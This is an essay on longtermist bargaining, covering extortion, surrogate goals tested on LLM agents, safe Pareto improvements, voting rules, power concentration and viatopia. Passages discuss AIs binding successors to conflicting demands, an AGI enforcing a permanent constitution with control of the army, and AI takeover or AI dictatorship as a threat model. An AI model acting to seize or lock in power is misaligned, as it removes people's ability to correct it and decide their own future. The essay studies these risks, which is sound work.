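Bob could commit to never giving in. If Alice believes him and has no other victims in mind, she gains nothing by threatening him. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* explains why his commitment might not deter her if she has twenty targets. When one resists, she can frighten the other nineteen by carrying out her threat. At the prices in the table, pressing the button once costs her $500, and nineteen payments bring in $19,000. She would still make a small profit if only seven paid and she pressed the button on the other thirteen.

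Commitments can also conflict. If Alice has bound herself to press the button and Bob has bound himself to refuse, they end up with the worst outcome in the table. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes a similar danger in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

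The law could forbid threats instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that threatening to commit a crime is often a crime already, and that many legal systems recognise that people can sign contracts under duress. But Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad without it, even if this distresses her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be very hard to define harmful threats objectively, and they aren't sure every group would accept such a ban and keep to it.

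A court would find it hard to distinguish extortion from ordinary moral trade, partly because it would have to know what Alice would have done if Bob did not object. Bob's payment to stop her from building cruel farms is an ordinary moral trade if she was going to build them anyway because they were profitable, but she is extorting him if she planned them only because he would object.

A bargaining rule that didn't reward threats would face the same problem. It could measure everyone's gains from the default, which is $10,000 each in the money example, so Alice would gain nothing from her button. But the groups would have to agree on the default, and those who expected to profit from threats would have little reason to accept the rule.

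### Giving extorters something harmless to threaten

If people can't prevent threats, they may be able to make threats less harmful when they are carried out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's history of the idea, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing this in 2016. Tobias Baumann later published it and coined the term "surrogate goals".

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and so changes her values to also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses his demand and he makes the sphere, she has lost nothing she originally cared about.

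In the money example, Bob could have an AI agent act for him and design it to respond to a threat by Alice to burn $500 of her own money as it would to a threat to press the button. Burning the money costs her no more than pressing the button, so she can threaten that instead. If she carries out this threat, she has $9,500 and Bob keeps his $10,000. But if the agent pays, Bob still loses $1,000. Giving the agent this kind of surrogate goal therefore reduces the harm from executed threats without preventing extortion. If extorters burned 1% of all resources instead of using them to create suffering, the future would lose only 1% of its value, however heavily bads weigh against goods.

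A surrogate goal works only if extorters believe it is real. People who have one may want to hide it, because revealing it invites threats, so Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it or building it into AI systems from the start.

The surrogate should also be just as attractive to threaten as the original. If it is more attractive, people will receive more threats. If it is less attractive, extorters may go back to threatening the original, or punish people for adopting the surrogate. Matching the two is hard when costs change or only the extorter knows them. Baumann tried to model this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

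Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several people care about the same thing. If each member of a family adopts a different surrogate, an extorter may still prefer one death threat that frightens them all. Similarly, Alice might prefer to threaten animals if that puts pressure on a hundred groups at once.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking a user's business, or to burn the $100. They wanted the agent to give in to both threats equally often.

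Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much worse than two other methods. In one, the researchers trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, further on examples. In the other, they used three separate prompts. A model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally made a decision from a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. The researchers separated the steps partly because they worried that a model would be less likely to give in if its prompt revealed that the threat was harmless. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. These experiments tested how an agent responds to threats, but not whether a real extorter would trust it to respond that way.

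### Improving a bargain without agreeing who would win

Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called "safe Pareto improvements" in 2022. These are changes to how people bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war, so the stronger side would keep its advantage without anyone having to fight.

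The two sides may not agree on those chances. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how the two sides can sometimes avoid having to agree on them. Their example is a game of Chicken in which two players choose whether to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each player may expect the other to swerve, so they may not be able to agree on a compromise.

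They agree instead to write their choices on paper, reveal them together, and then carry out an improved version of the result. Each payoff of x becomes 0.5x + 2.5:

- −9 becomes −2
- 1 becomes 3
- 3 becomes 4
- 5 stays at 5

The formula changes all of the payoffs in the same way, so the players should dare or swerve as they would in the original game, and neither can end up worse off.

The improvement is possible because the second player has another move, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose it without payment, but it becomes worthwhile if the first player promises to hand over part of the 8. If both players dare on paper, a lottery decides whether they really clash or both swerve. In a symmetric game of Chicken without the extra move, payments between the players can't produce such an improvement.

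Players may also disagree about which improvement to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this with computer programs that renegotiate when their original demands conflict. In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its side's favourite, they don't meet and both sides get 0. Renegotiation can move them to the third slot. More generally, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side can expect at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

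Making conflict less harmful could also encourage people to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects groups to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't give others a reason to raise their original demands. It also warns that AI developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by requiring human approval for any change to an AI's values when no human might be available to give it.

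All of these formal results depend on whether people can verify and trust one another's commitments. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original framework, people let representatives play for them and agree to give those representatives different goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that others would then need to see much of how each representative makes decisions, which seems impossible when the decisions happen in human minds. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other's source code exactly, which they call an idealised framework. The game on paper needs less, because observers only have to check afterwards whether the players kept their promises. Courts or the players' concern for reputation could then enforce the agreement.

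The ability to make binding commitments also helps extorters. Bob's best reason to refuse Alice is his doubt that she would waste $500, and an unbreakable contract to press the button would remove that doubt. Better commitments could therefore make threats more effective before making them less harmful.

### The verdicts, and whether they follow

Forethought uses these points to judge whether partial convergence followed by trade would produce a mostly-great future. The answer depends on which type of moral view is correct. The middle column assumes that people spend a small but meaningful share of resources carrying out threats.

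| If the correct view is... | With executed threats | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, counts goods and bads jointly, bads don't weigh heavily | Mostly-great future likely | Mostly great |
| Bounded above, counts them jointly, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Mostly great |
| Bounded above, counts them separately, floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Unlikely, and probably worth zero at most | Mostly great |
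| Bounded above, counts them separately, no floor or a far deeper one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Mostly great |
| Linear, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless rivals can share resources | Not mostly great |
| Linear, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Not mostly great |

The bounded rows cover only views with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Other bounded views are almost linear in practice, so they belong in the last two rows.

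For bounded views that count goods and bads jointly, the verdict depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. Forethought says executed threats would offset some of the value of the goods, but on these views a vast civilisation can contain many bads and still come close to the upper bound on value. If it spends 1% of its resources on executed threats and the rest on goods, the threats would spoil the future only if bads weighed about 99 times as much as goods. If it still spent 1% on threats but only 10% on things that were good on the correct view, a weight of about 10 would be enough.

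For bounded views that count goods and bads separately, executed threats would be disastrous, since bads at just one star among 10²² can be enough to keep a future from being mostly great. But this also means that preventing threats doesn't seem to be enough to make the future mostly great, because people could still create that much suffering through accidents, neglect or projects they sincerely value. Supporters of the correct view would need few resources for their own goods, so they could spend the rest paying others to avoid bads. But they would have to reach almost everyone, since a single group that refused payment could spoil the future by creating bads at one star. The optimistic verdict for these views therefore holds only if civilisation produces almost no bads from any source.

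For linear views, the main obstacle is the share of resources that the correct view's supporters control. If bads and goods weigh equally, using 1% of resources to carry out threats lowers the future's value by only two percentage points, so preventing threats helps little. The verdict that linear views fail even without threats seems to conflict with Forethought's own main example, in which total utilitarians, who hold a linear view, get nearly everything they want by trading for distant galaxies. So the pessimistic verdict also depends on Forethought's expectation that many other groups will come to want those galaxies just as much.

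## How power, decision rules and timing shape a compromise

The conclusions about trade depend on three assumptions: supporters of the correct view take part in the bargaining, nobody stops them from using what they win, and the bargain happens while the future can still be changed. Each assumption could fail even if everyone keeps their agreements and nobody makes threats.

### How many people hold power

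Forethought counts concentration of power as a major obstacle to compromise because a small group of rulers may include no one who holds the correct moral view. If 1% of people hold that view, a single ruler picked at random has a 99% chance of not holding it. With ten random rulers, the chance that none of them holds it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

This isn't yet a complete argument for spreading power. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD pointed out that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually high share of people with the correct view. The expected share is 1% however many rulers there are, but the variance is higher with fewer rulers, since under a single ruler the correct view has either all the power or none.

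Variance in the share of power in the right hands is harmful if each extra bit of power adds less value than the one before, so that value is a concave function of that share. Trade can make the function concave, because a minority may be able to get most of what it wants by trading with its first few per cent of power. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had meant to make this argument.

The earlier galaxy example shows how large the effect could be. Trade there multiplied the total utilitarians' holdings by about 51, until at roughly 2% of all power they could buy everything they wanted. If they are right about ethics and make up 1% of the population, the results are:

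| Number of random rulers | Chance that none holds the correct view | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.45 |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.51 |

Without trade, the expected value would be 0.01 in every row, so the variance argument is only as strong as the case for trade. If the correct view is linear and most other groups want every galaxy too, a tenth of the power produces about a tenth of the value, and picking a dictator by lottery is no worse on average than sharing power.

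Moorhouse added that views on which the value of goods levels off are usually more sensitive to bads, and that more actors might produce more goods and more bads. Suppose one ruler in a thousand would create enough suffering to ruin the future on such a view. The chance of avoiding this is 99.9% with one randomly chosen ruler, but only about 37% with a thousand.

Real dictators, however, aren't a random sample of people. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) warns that people who seize global power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. If such people are also ten times less likely to reach the correct view, the expected value of a single ruler falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This loss comes from the ruler's lower chance of being correct, so it doesn't depend on trade.

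Some people who worry about human extinction would still prefer few rulers, because every group that can build a dangerous AI or a biological weapon adds to the risk. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is only 37%. With five such groups, it is 95%.

MacAskill told Wiblin that this is "not an insane view", but he would rather have several democracies build superintelligence together than have one country do it alone. Any one democracy might become authoritarian, but five probably wouldn't all do so. If each had an independent 30% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.2%. Each country would also have reason to insist that their shared AI refuse to help any leader stage a coup.

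The risks may not be independent, though, because the same technology could make workers and soldiers unnecessary in all five countries at once. MacAskill also acknowledges a "huge tension" between building one joint project and keeping power spread out.

### What the rules allow and reward

Even when power is widely spread, a majority may forbid what a minority values most. Forethought compares this to the way most rich countries criminalise distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values highly and which are arguably not very harmful to society. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that, for a hedonist, these laws arguably ban the best goods money can buy.

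A future majority might similarly outlaw a blissful state of mind it finds distasteful. If the best legal alternative is a third as good, hedonists could achieve only a third of the value possible on their view, even if they owned every galaxy.

Letting people trade would often avoid such bans. Suppose 90 people would each pay $1 to stop a practice, and ten people would each pay $100 to keep it. A vote would ban it, 90 to 10. But if the ten could pay each objector $2, they would spend $180 to keep something worth $1,000 to them, and everyone would be better off. Still, a society that could never ban anything would have to allow people to create miserable digital servants. So a society needs some way to distinguish a minority's harmless practices from its cruel ones, and people with different moral views will disagree about where that line falls.

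Voters may also have reasons to ignore what they think is best. Forethought notes that a democratic system can encourage people to vote to show loyalty to their social group. One vote among millions almost never changes the result, but a voter's friends may care a great deal about which side the voter takes.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) also criticises plurality voting, in which each voter names one option and the most popular wins. If 40% of voters want plan X, 35% want Y and 25% want Z, X wins even if the other 60% all rank it last. Under approval voting, people can support as many options as they like, so Y and Z could each get 60%.

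Researchers have known about better voting methods for decades, but hardly any major institution uses them. According to Forethought, this is because changing the rules changes who has power. Superintelligent advice may not help much, since the people who benefit from a bad rule can already learn that it is bad. The rules people choose early could therefore last a long time.

Another choice is whether a rule should satisfy people's preferences or pool their judgements about what is right. Suppose 60 people think the galaxies should hold wise minds and 40 think they should hold blissful ones. A rule that satisfies preferences might divide the galaxies 60 to 40. A rule that pools judgements, such as the Kemeny–Young method, treats each vote as evidence about which view is right. Kemeny–Young picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' own rankings. With only two options, the majority's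 favourite ranks first, so wise minds would get every galaxy.

If exactly one side is right, and each person independently has a 55% chance of being right, the odds that the majority is right are (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. Giving the majority everything then has an expected value of about 0.98 on the correct view, compared with 0.60 for dividing the galaxies.

But the votes are much weaker evidence if people didn't judge independently, for example because they all asked the same AI. If moral realism is false, there may be no shared fact for the votes to be evidence about. And if people are wrong more often than right, pooling their judgements makes things worse, whereas dividing the galaxies guarantees at least 0.4 whoever is right.

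### When people bargain

The same rule can also give very different results at different times. Forethought's example is Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each side's gain is the difference between how well it does under a deal and how well it would do with no agreement. The Nash rule picks the deal that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

maximise (A's value − A's value without a deal) × (B's value − B's value without a deal).

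*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts the Nash rule, which chooses the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains, with the utilitarian approach, which adds up everyone's values and chooses the largest total. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the Nash rule never leaves one side with no gain when both could gain.

Suppose A values an outcome at the share of all resources A gets, from 0 to 1. B gains 1 from the first 1% of resources, which is enough for a comfortable life, and only 0.001 from each further percentage point.

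If neither side would get anything without a deal, the Nash rule gives B 1% and A 99%. The product of their gains is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Moving one more percentage point to B would lower A's gain to 0.98 and raise B's only to 1.001, so the product would fall to about 0.981.

Now suppose B owns that first 1% before they bargain over the rest. If B gets a further share y, B's gain is 0.1y and A's is 0.99 − y. The product of these gains is largest when y is 0.495, so they split the remaining resources equally. A gets 49.5% instead of 99%, although neither side's preferences have changed.

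If A's view is correct, waiting lowers the value of the future from 0.99, which is near-best, to 0.495, which is just short of mostly great. If B's view is correct, the early deal is worth about 0.91 of what B could get from owning everything, and the late deal about 0.95. So the early deal is near-best on both views. Forethought expects something similar in reality once people are very rich.

But B has little reason to accept the early deal. Someone who expects to own 1% soon can refuse to bargain until then and end up with 50.5%. The early deal also favours A so much partly because B is desperate, which many people would consider unfair.

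Power also affects the split. If A could take 40% of all resources without any agreement, the Nash rule would give A 69.5% in the late bargain. A could also gain by making the no-deal outcome worse for B, which is why extortion is dangerous.

Choosing the split with the highest total value gives A 99% in both cases, on the scales used here, because A always gets more value from the remaining resources. But if we multiplied B's values by 20, the same rule would give B everything. The Nash result wouldn't change, because multiplying one side's gains by a constant doesn't affect which split has the largest product. Adding up values therefore avoids the timing problem, but it requires people to compare value across rival views.

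The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. It gives A about 92% in the early bargain and 49.5% in the late one. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains why the two bargaining rules agree in the late case. They give the same answer when both sides value some resource linearly and can compensate each other with it.

Another reason to bargain early, MacAskill points out, is that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so everyone is behind a kind of veil of ignorance. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of ending up in a minority whose favourite goods the majority would ban. They might all support protecting minorities now, as insurance. After reflection, 90% of them would know they didn't need it.

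### Futures that nobody chooses

People may never get to choose the future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had chosen this for humanity.

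Digital minds could evolve much faster, because people could copy them and modify them to be better workers. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. In space, groups that used all their resources to spread might gradually replace groups that used some for other things. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied isn't evolutionary by Assadi's definition if the main actors could have agreed to it beforehand.

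Modern societies do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests that the freedom to make such choices may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition will have much longer to eliminate those that remain.

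Assadi lists three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many groups, or weapons and terrain that make defence much easier than attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, it is at least as likely as their all being missing. If each has a 50% chance of being missing, given that the previous ones are, the chance that all three are missing is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but his argument shows how confident someone must be about the future to dismiss the risk.

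A world government would reduce competition but could concentrate power. Strong defences would let many groups survive without one, but those groups would keep whatever they had at the start.

False ideas that spread easily are another obstacle, even when they aren't moral ideas. If nearly everyone came to believe, wrongly, that digital minds feel nothing, even people with the correct values might trade away their claim to protect them. Both sides would think the trade was good, but it could be a disaster.

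### Decisions that nobody can undo

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve detailed goals, and run institutions that pursue them, for at least millions of years. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might do this with a constitution. The power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of the AGI in many places. It could periodically reload the original AGI to check that later versions' goals hadn't changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

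The first division of space could last just as long if star systems are easy to defend. Under a "finders keepers" rule, almost everything would go to whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and in an auction it would go to whoever is richest. People could still trade star systems later, but the first division would determine what each side had to offer. That division could happen soon after AI transforms the economy, since MacAskill thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to launch small spacecraft to every reachable galaxy.

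A group could gain permanent control in stages. It might secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent permanent rule could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for it.

Moral trade also depends on agreements that people can enforce, and technology that makes good agreements unbreakable would do the same for bad ones. This weakens the case for bargaining early. An early bargain may be more generous to minorities, but the people making it will know less about what they are giving away.

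### Aiming for a good place to decide from

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed that humanity aim for a halfway stage instead of aiming directly at an ideal society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls this stage "viatopia" ("by way of this place") and defines it as one from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know that higher ground will help them find out.

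MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the perfect society. Past utopias often look dystopian now, and he expects today's to look no better to our descendants. He also contrasts it with protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Protopianism gives little guidance when problems conflict. For example, faster AI progress would cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prevent a catastrophe.

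His provisional list for viatopia includes things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants a society that keeps many futures possible, encourages people to reflect, and lets better arguments win over time. These arrangements should be hard to overturn.

One advantage of the proposal over moral convergence is that it lets people leave their ultimate goals unsettled. Today's agreement about useful things such as health and wealth may be enough for them to build viatopia together.

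In the full interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a "slightly vacuous notion". MacAskill replied that it was deliberately a framework, but not a trivial one. For example, it gives a reason not to give control of the world to an AI that follows somebody's favourite moral theory, and it may be a reason to accept slower medical progress to avoid a permanent mistake.

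These recommendations are substantive, but they don't include ways to overcome the obstacles. For better arguments to win, false ideas must stop spreading more easily than true ones. A society that takes time to reflect must also hold off competitors that don't, so it needs one of Assadi's three safeguards. MacAskill leaves open how widely to spread power, who should have it, when to make the major decisions and which rules to use, although these choices largely determine who gets what from a compromise.

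Keeping many futures possible may also conflict with making the arrangements hard to overturn. Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill liked the analogy. He recalled that about 40 people spent three months designing the United States and set procedures that left room for debate and later change. But enslaved people had no say in those procedures, and the Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Digital minds could similarly have no say when people settle the terms of viatopia, and if an AGI enforces those terms, they may be much harder for later generations to amend.

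## How good a future to expect, and what follows for action

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later led him to raise this estimate to nearly 10%. He lowered it slightly after he and Moorhouse analysed those arguments in more depth, and Forethought gives the resulting figure as 5–10%.

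He calls the figure his "own best guess" and doesn't calculate it from a model. An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a future worth almost nothing otherwise, or a guaranteed future worth 7% as much as the best. Anyone unsure about ethics also has to average over moral views, and the result depends heavily on how they compare those views. In the earlier example with three rival views, rescaling one of them cut the relative value of common-sense utopia from 0.53 to less than 0.0003.

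The estimate also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. In his forum summary with Moorhouse, MacAskill sets aside "s-risks", or risks of astronomical suffering, and calls this "a big caveat". Suppose 95% of the futures in which humanity survives have an average value of 0.07, and the other 5% are as bad as the best future is good. The expected value is then 0.95 × 0.07 − 0.05, which is less than 0.02. If the bad futures are twice as bad, the expected value falls below zero.

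MacAskill suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities to do good more often than they create terrible things, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his forum introduction to the series, objected that survival itself could be bad if wild animals or digital minds mostly suffer. MacAskill agreed with the main point but expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future population. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and digital minds could use far more of it than animals can. If he is right, whether survival is good will depend mainly on how people treat digital minds.

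### How much there is to gain

Forethought's *Supplement* to the series treats the value of the future as roughly the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by the expected value of the future given survival. MacAskill illustrates this with values of 80% and 10%. On those numbers, making survival certain would add 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future ideal would add 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Raising the expected value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing every risk to survival.

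A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* took MacAskill to mean that survival was almost assured, and objected that the chance of disaster can't be put below 10% because superhuman AI is so hard to align. MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on survival being that likely. If the chance of survival is below 80%, improving surviving futures has less of an advantage over ensuring survival, but even at 50%, making surviving futures ideal would add nine times as much value as making survival certain. The two would add equal value only if the chance of survival fell to 10%.

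Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, reaches a similar conclusion. The blogger, who now works for Forethought, thinks the chance of a near-best future is close to one in ten. In the post's example, humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct and, if it survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future, and all other surviving futures are worth 1% as much. Eliminating extinction would then be worth as much as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points. (The post puts this at 1.9, but its own numbers give 1.2.)

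These comparisons measure the size of each problem, but there may be little anyone can do about even an enormous problem. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and he claims only that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as high a priority as making sure it survives.

### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman raised a difficulty in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. If the future's value is the product of many factors, and people will get most of them wrong, there is a great deal to gain, but improving one factor still leaves the others low. For example, raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best to 10⁻⁹ multiplies it by ten but still leaves almost all of the possible value unachieved.

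Shulman thought that far more was at stake in worlds where better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth systematically lead people to get things right. Such a civilisation would reach the optimum unless something stopped it, so the most valuable work is to prevent such disruptions. His example is a permanent dictatorship, under a human or an AI, that does crazy things or starts with very bad values.

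MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors: "If 100, then yes. If 5, then maybe not." So the best opportunities might be in worlds with only a few factors. He added that people could make the difference in worlds where society has got all but one factor right, or could try to improve all the factors together.

To see how much the number matters, suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the world is fragile, with every factor at 0.5, and a 10% chance that it will reach the best future unless something disrupts it. The same effort could either raise one factor from 0.50 to 0.51 or reduce the chance of disruption by one percentage point.

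| What the effort does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Raises one of five factors in the fragile world | 0.9 × 0.5⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006 |
| Raises one of ten factors in the fragile world | 0.9 × 0.5⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002 |
| Reduces disruption in the other world | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |

With five factors, the values of the two kinds of work are in the same range, as MacAskill suggests. With ten factors, preventing disruption is more than 50 times as valuable, even though the world where it helps is one-ninth as likely.

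In his other suggestions, MacAskill concedes more to Shulman. A society that gets everything right except one thing is already close to the kind of world Shulman wants to protect. Moorhouse also accepted that making the factors more correlated could amount to preventing the kind of disruption Shulman described.

A great future could be easy to reach either because people would converge on the right values or because the correct moral view is easygoing. MacAskill agreed that people should focus on worlds where convergence is likely. But he denied that they should act as if an easygoing view were true just because it makes a high score easier to reach, since a score of 1 on one moral view may represent much less value than a score of 1 on another.

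### Whether pessimism justifies seeking power

Doubts about convergence might seem to support a more selfish plan. If only a narrow range of futures is great on your values, and few other people will come to share those values, perhaps you should get as much power as you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this conclusion after considering who would come to hold the correct view and act on it under good conditions:

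- **Almost no convergence:** beings who start with different preferences end up with different values, even if they are all human.
- **Human convergence:** humans generally come to agree with one another, but AIs and aliens generally don't agree with them.
- **Broad convergence:** a fairly high proportion of humans, AIs and aliens come to agree.

Many people expect humans, or just their compatriots or fellow believers, to converge on the same moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this has become less plausible, because ordinary human preferences leave so many of the free parameters in ethics open. For humans to agree on a very narrow target, something about the world would have to lead them to it. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or the goodness of an experience might be evident to whoever has it. Either should lead AIs and aliens to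 the same target too.

This is a good but inconclusive reason to doubt that humans will converge. If people learn what is good by having experiences, an AI that feels nothing can't learn it that way, however intelligent it is. Humans might also agree closely enough without any such pull if many futures similar to the best one are nearly as good.

The case against seeking power then compares almost no convergence with broad convergence. Suppose there is almost no convergence and you hold a billionth of all power. The future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. That fraction is larger than your share of power because you might trade with others or influence major decisions. If you spend your life seeking power and increase your share a hundredfold, the future will be worth about a millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the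 power, a gain of roughly 0.000001.

Now suppose there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of survival and an expected value of 10% given survival. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001, the same amount. Raising the expected value given survival by one in a million adds 0.8 × 0.000001, which is nearly as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devotes their life to either task can achieve a larger increase than these, and so would do more good than a power-seeker in a world without convergence.

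The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who is 90% sure that there is almost no convergence should give gains in that scenario nine times as much weight. To do better than a power-seeker, they would have to raise the chance of survival by more than nine in 100,000.

Few people can have that much effect. If the chance of survival is 80%, it can rise by only 20 percentage points, so at most 20,000 people could each add one in 100,000, and at most about 2,200 could each add nine in 100,000. The argument is therefore most convincing when few people are working on the problem, or when someone has unusually good opportunities.

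It also fails for people who are already very powerful, as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote. Suppose someone who holds 1% of all power gets 10%, and the value they assign to the future rises in proportion, from 0.01 to 0.1. That gain is 90,000 times the gain in the example. Leaders of governments and AI companies would need other reasons not to seize power, such as respect for other people's rights or doubt about their own values, which could be mistaken.

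MacAskill offers a second reason to focus on broad convergence, though he and Moorhouse call it "much more debatable". He thinks that if there is almost no convergence, his values after reflection would probably be close to today's common sense, and he would care less about what happens on a cosmic scale. If there is broad convergence, he expects to care a great deal about what happens on that scale. This reason doesn't apply to someone who would want every galaxy whether or not anybody else agreed.

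Someone who acts on the assumption of broad convergence also has less reason to care which group is in charge. If AIs and humans would reach the same values under good conditions, the main task is to secure those conditions. An AI takeover, like a human dictatorship, could still be a disaster if it ended reflection before anyone had reached the right view.

### Whether the outcome is already settled

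Shulman's objection concerns worlds where one improvement achieves too little. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato instead consider the possibility that a great future is almost certain or almost impossible whatever people do, and that we don't know which. They develop this idea from the work of the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt.

They compare two city council votes, each with an even chance of passing. In one, the councillors are undecided and open to arguments. In the other, the mayor has already decided and the councillors will follow, but you don't know what the mayor decided. Lobbying the councillors seems more worthwhile in the first case, though the odds are the same in both.

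Let p be the chance that humanity reaches a mostly-great future if it survives. The model assumes that a given amount of effort always changes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount, α. For small changes, the effort then raises p by about

α × p × (1 − p).

If α is 0.1, the effort adds 2.5 percentage points when p is 50%, but only about a tenth of a point when p is 1% or 99%.

If nobody knows p, we have to average this gain over its possible values. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p². Since the average of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, the expected gain is

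α × [mean of p × (1 − mean of p) − variance of p].

For any given mean, greater uncertainty about p makes the work less promising. If p is definitely 10%, the bracket is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If instead p has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 82%, the mean is still 10%, but the bracket falls by 64%, to 0.032. If p could only be 0 or 1, the bracket would be zero and no effort would help.

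Moorhouse thinks p is most likely close to zero for our actual future. He gives perhaps 10% credence to p being between 10% and 95%, and a little to p being close to 100%. A civilisation might become almost sure to succeed once it reasons well enough to find its own mistakes, because correcting them would improve its reasoning further. He also thinks our civilisation's fate looks less settled than many others' would. It isn't obviously heading for total breakdown, but it isn't nearly as cautious and cooperative as one could imagine.

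With these guesses, uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. It affects work on survival less, because there is more evidence about survival. Nuclear near misses, for example, make it hard to believe that survival was guaranteed. Survival work therefore looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before.

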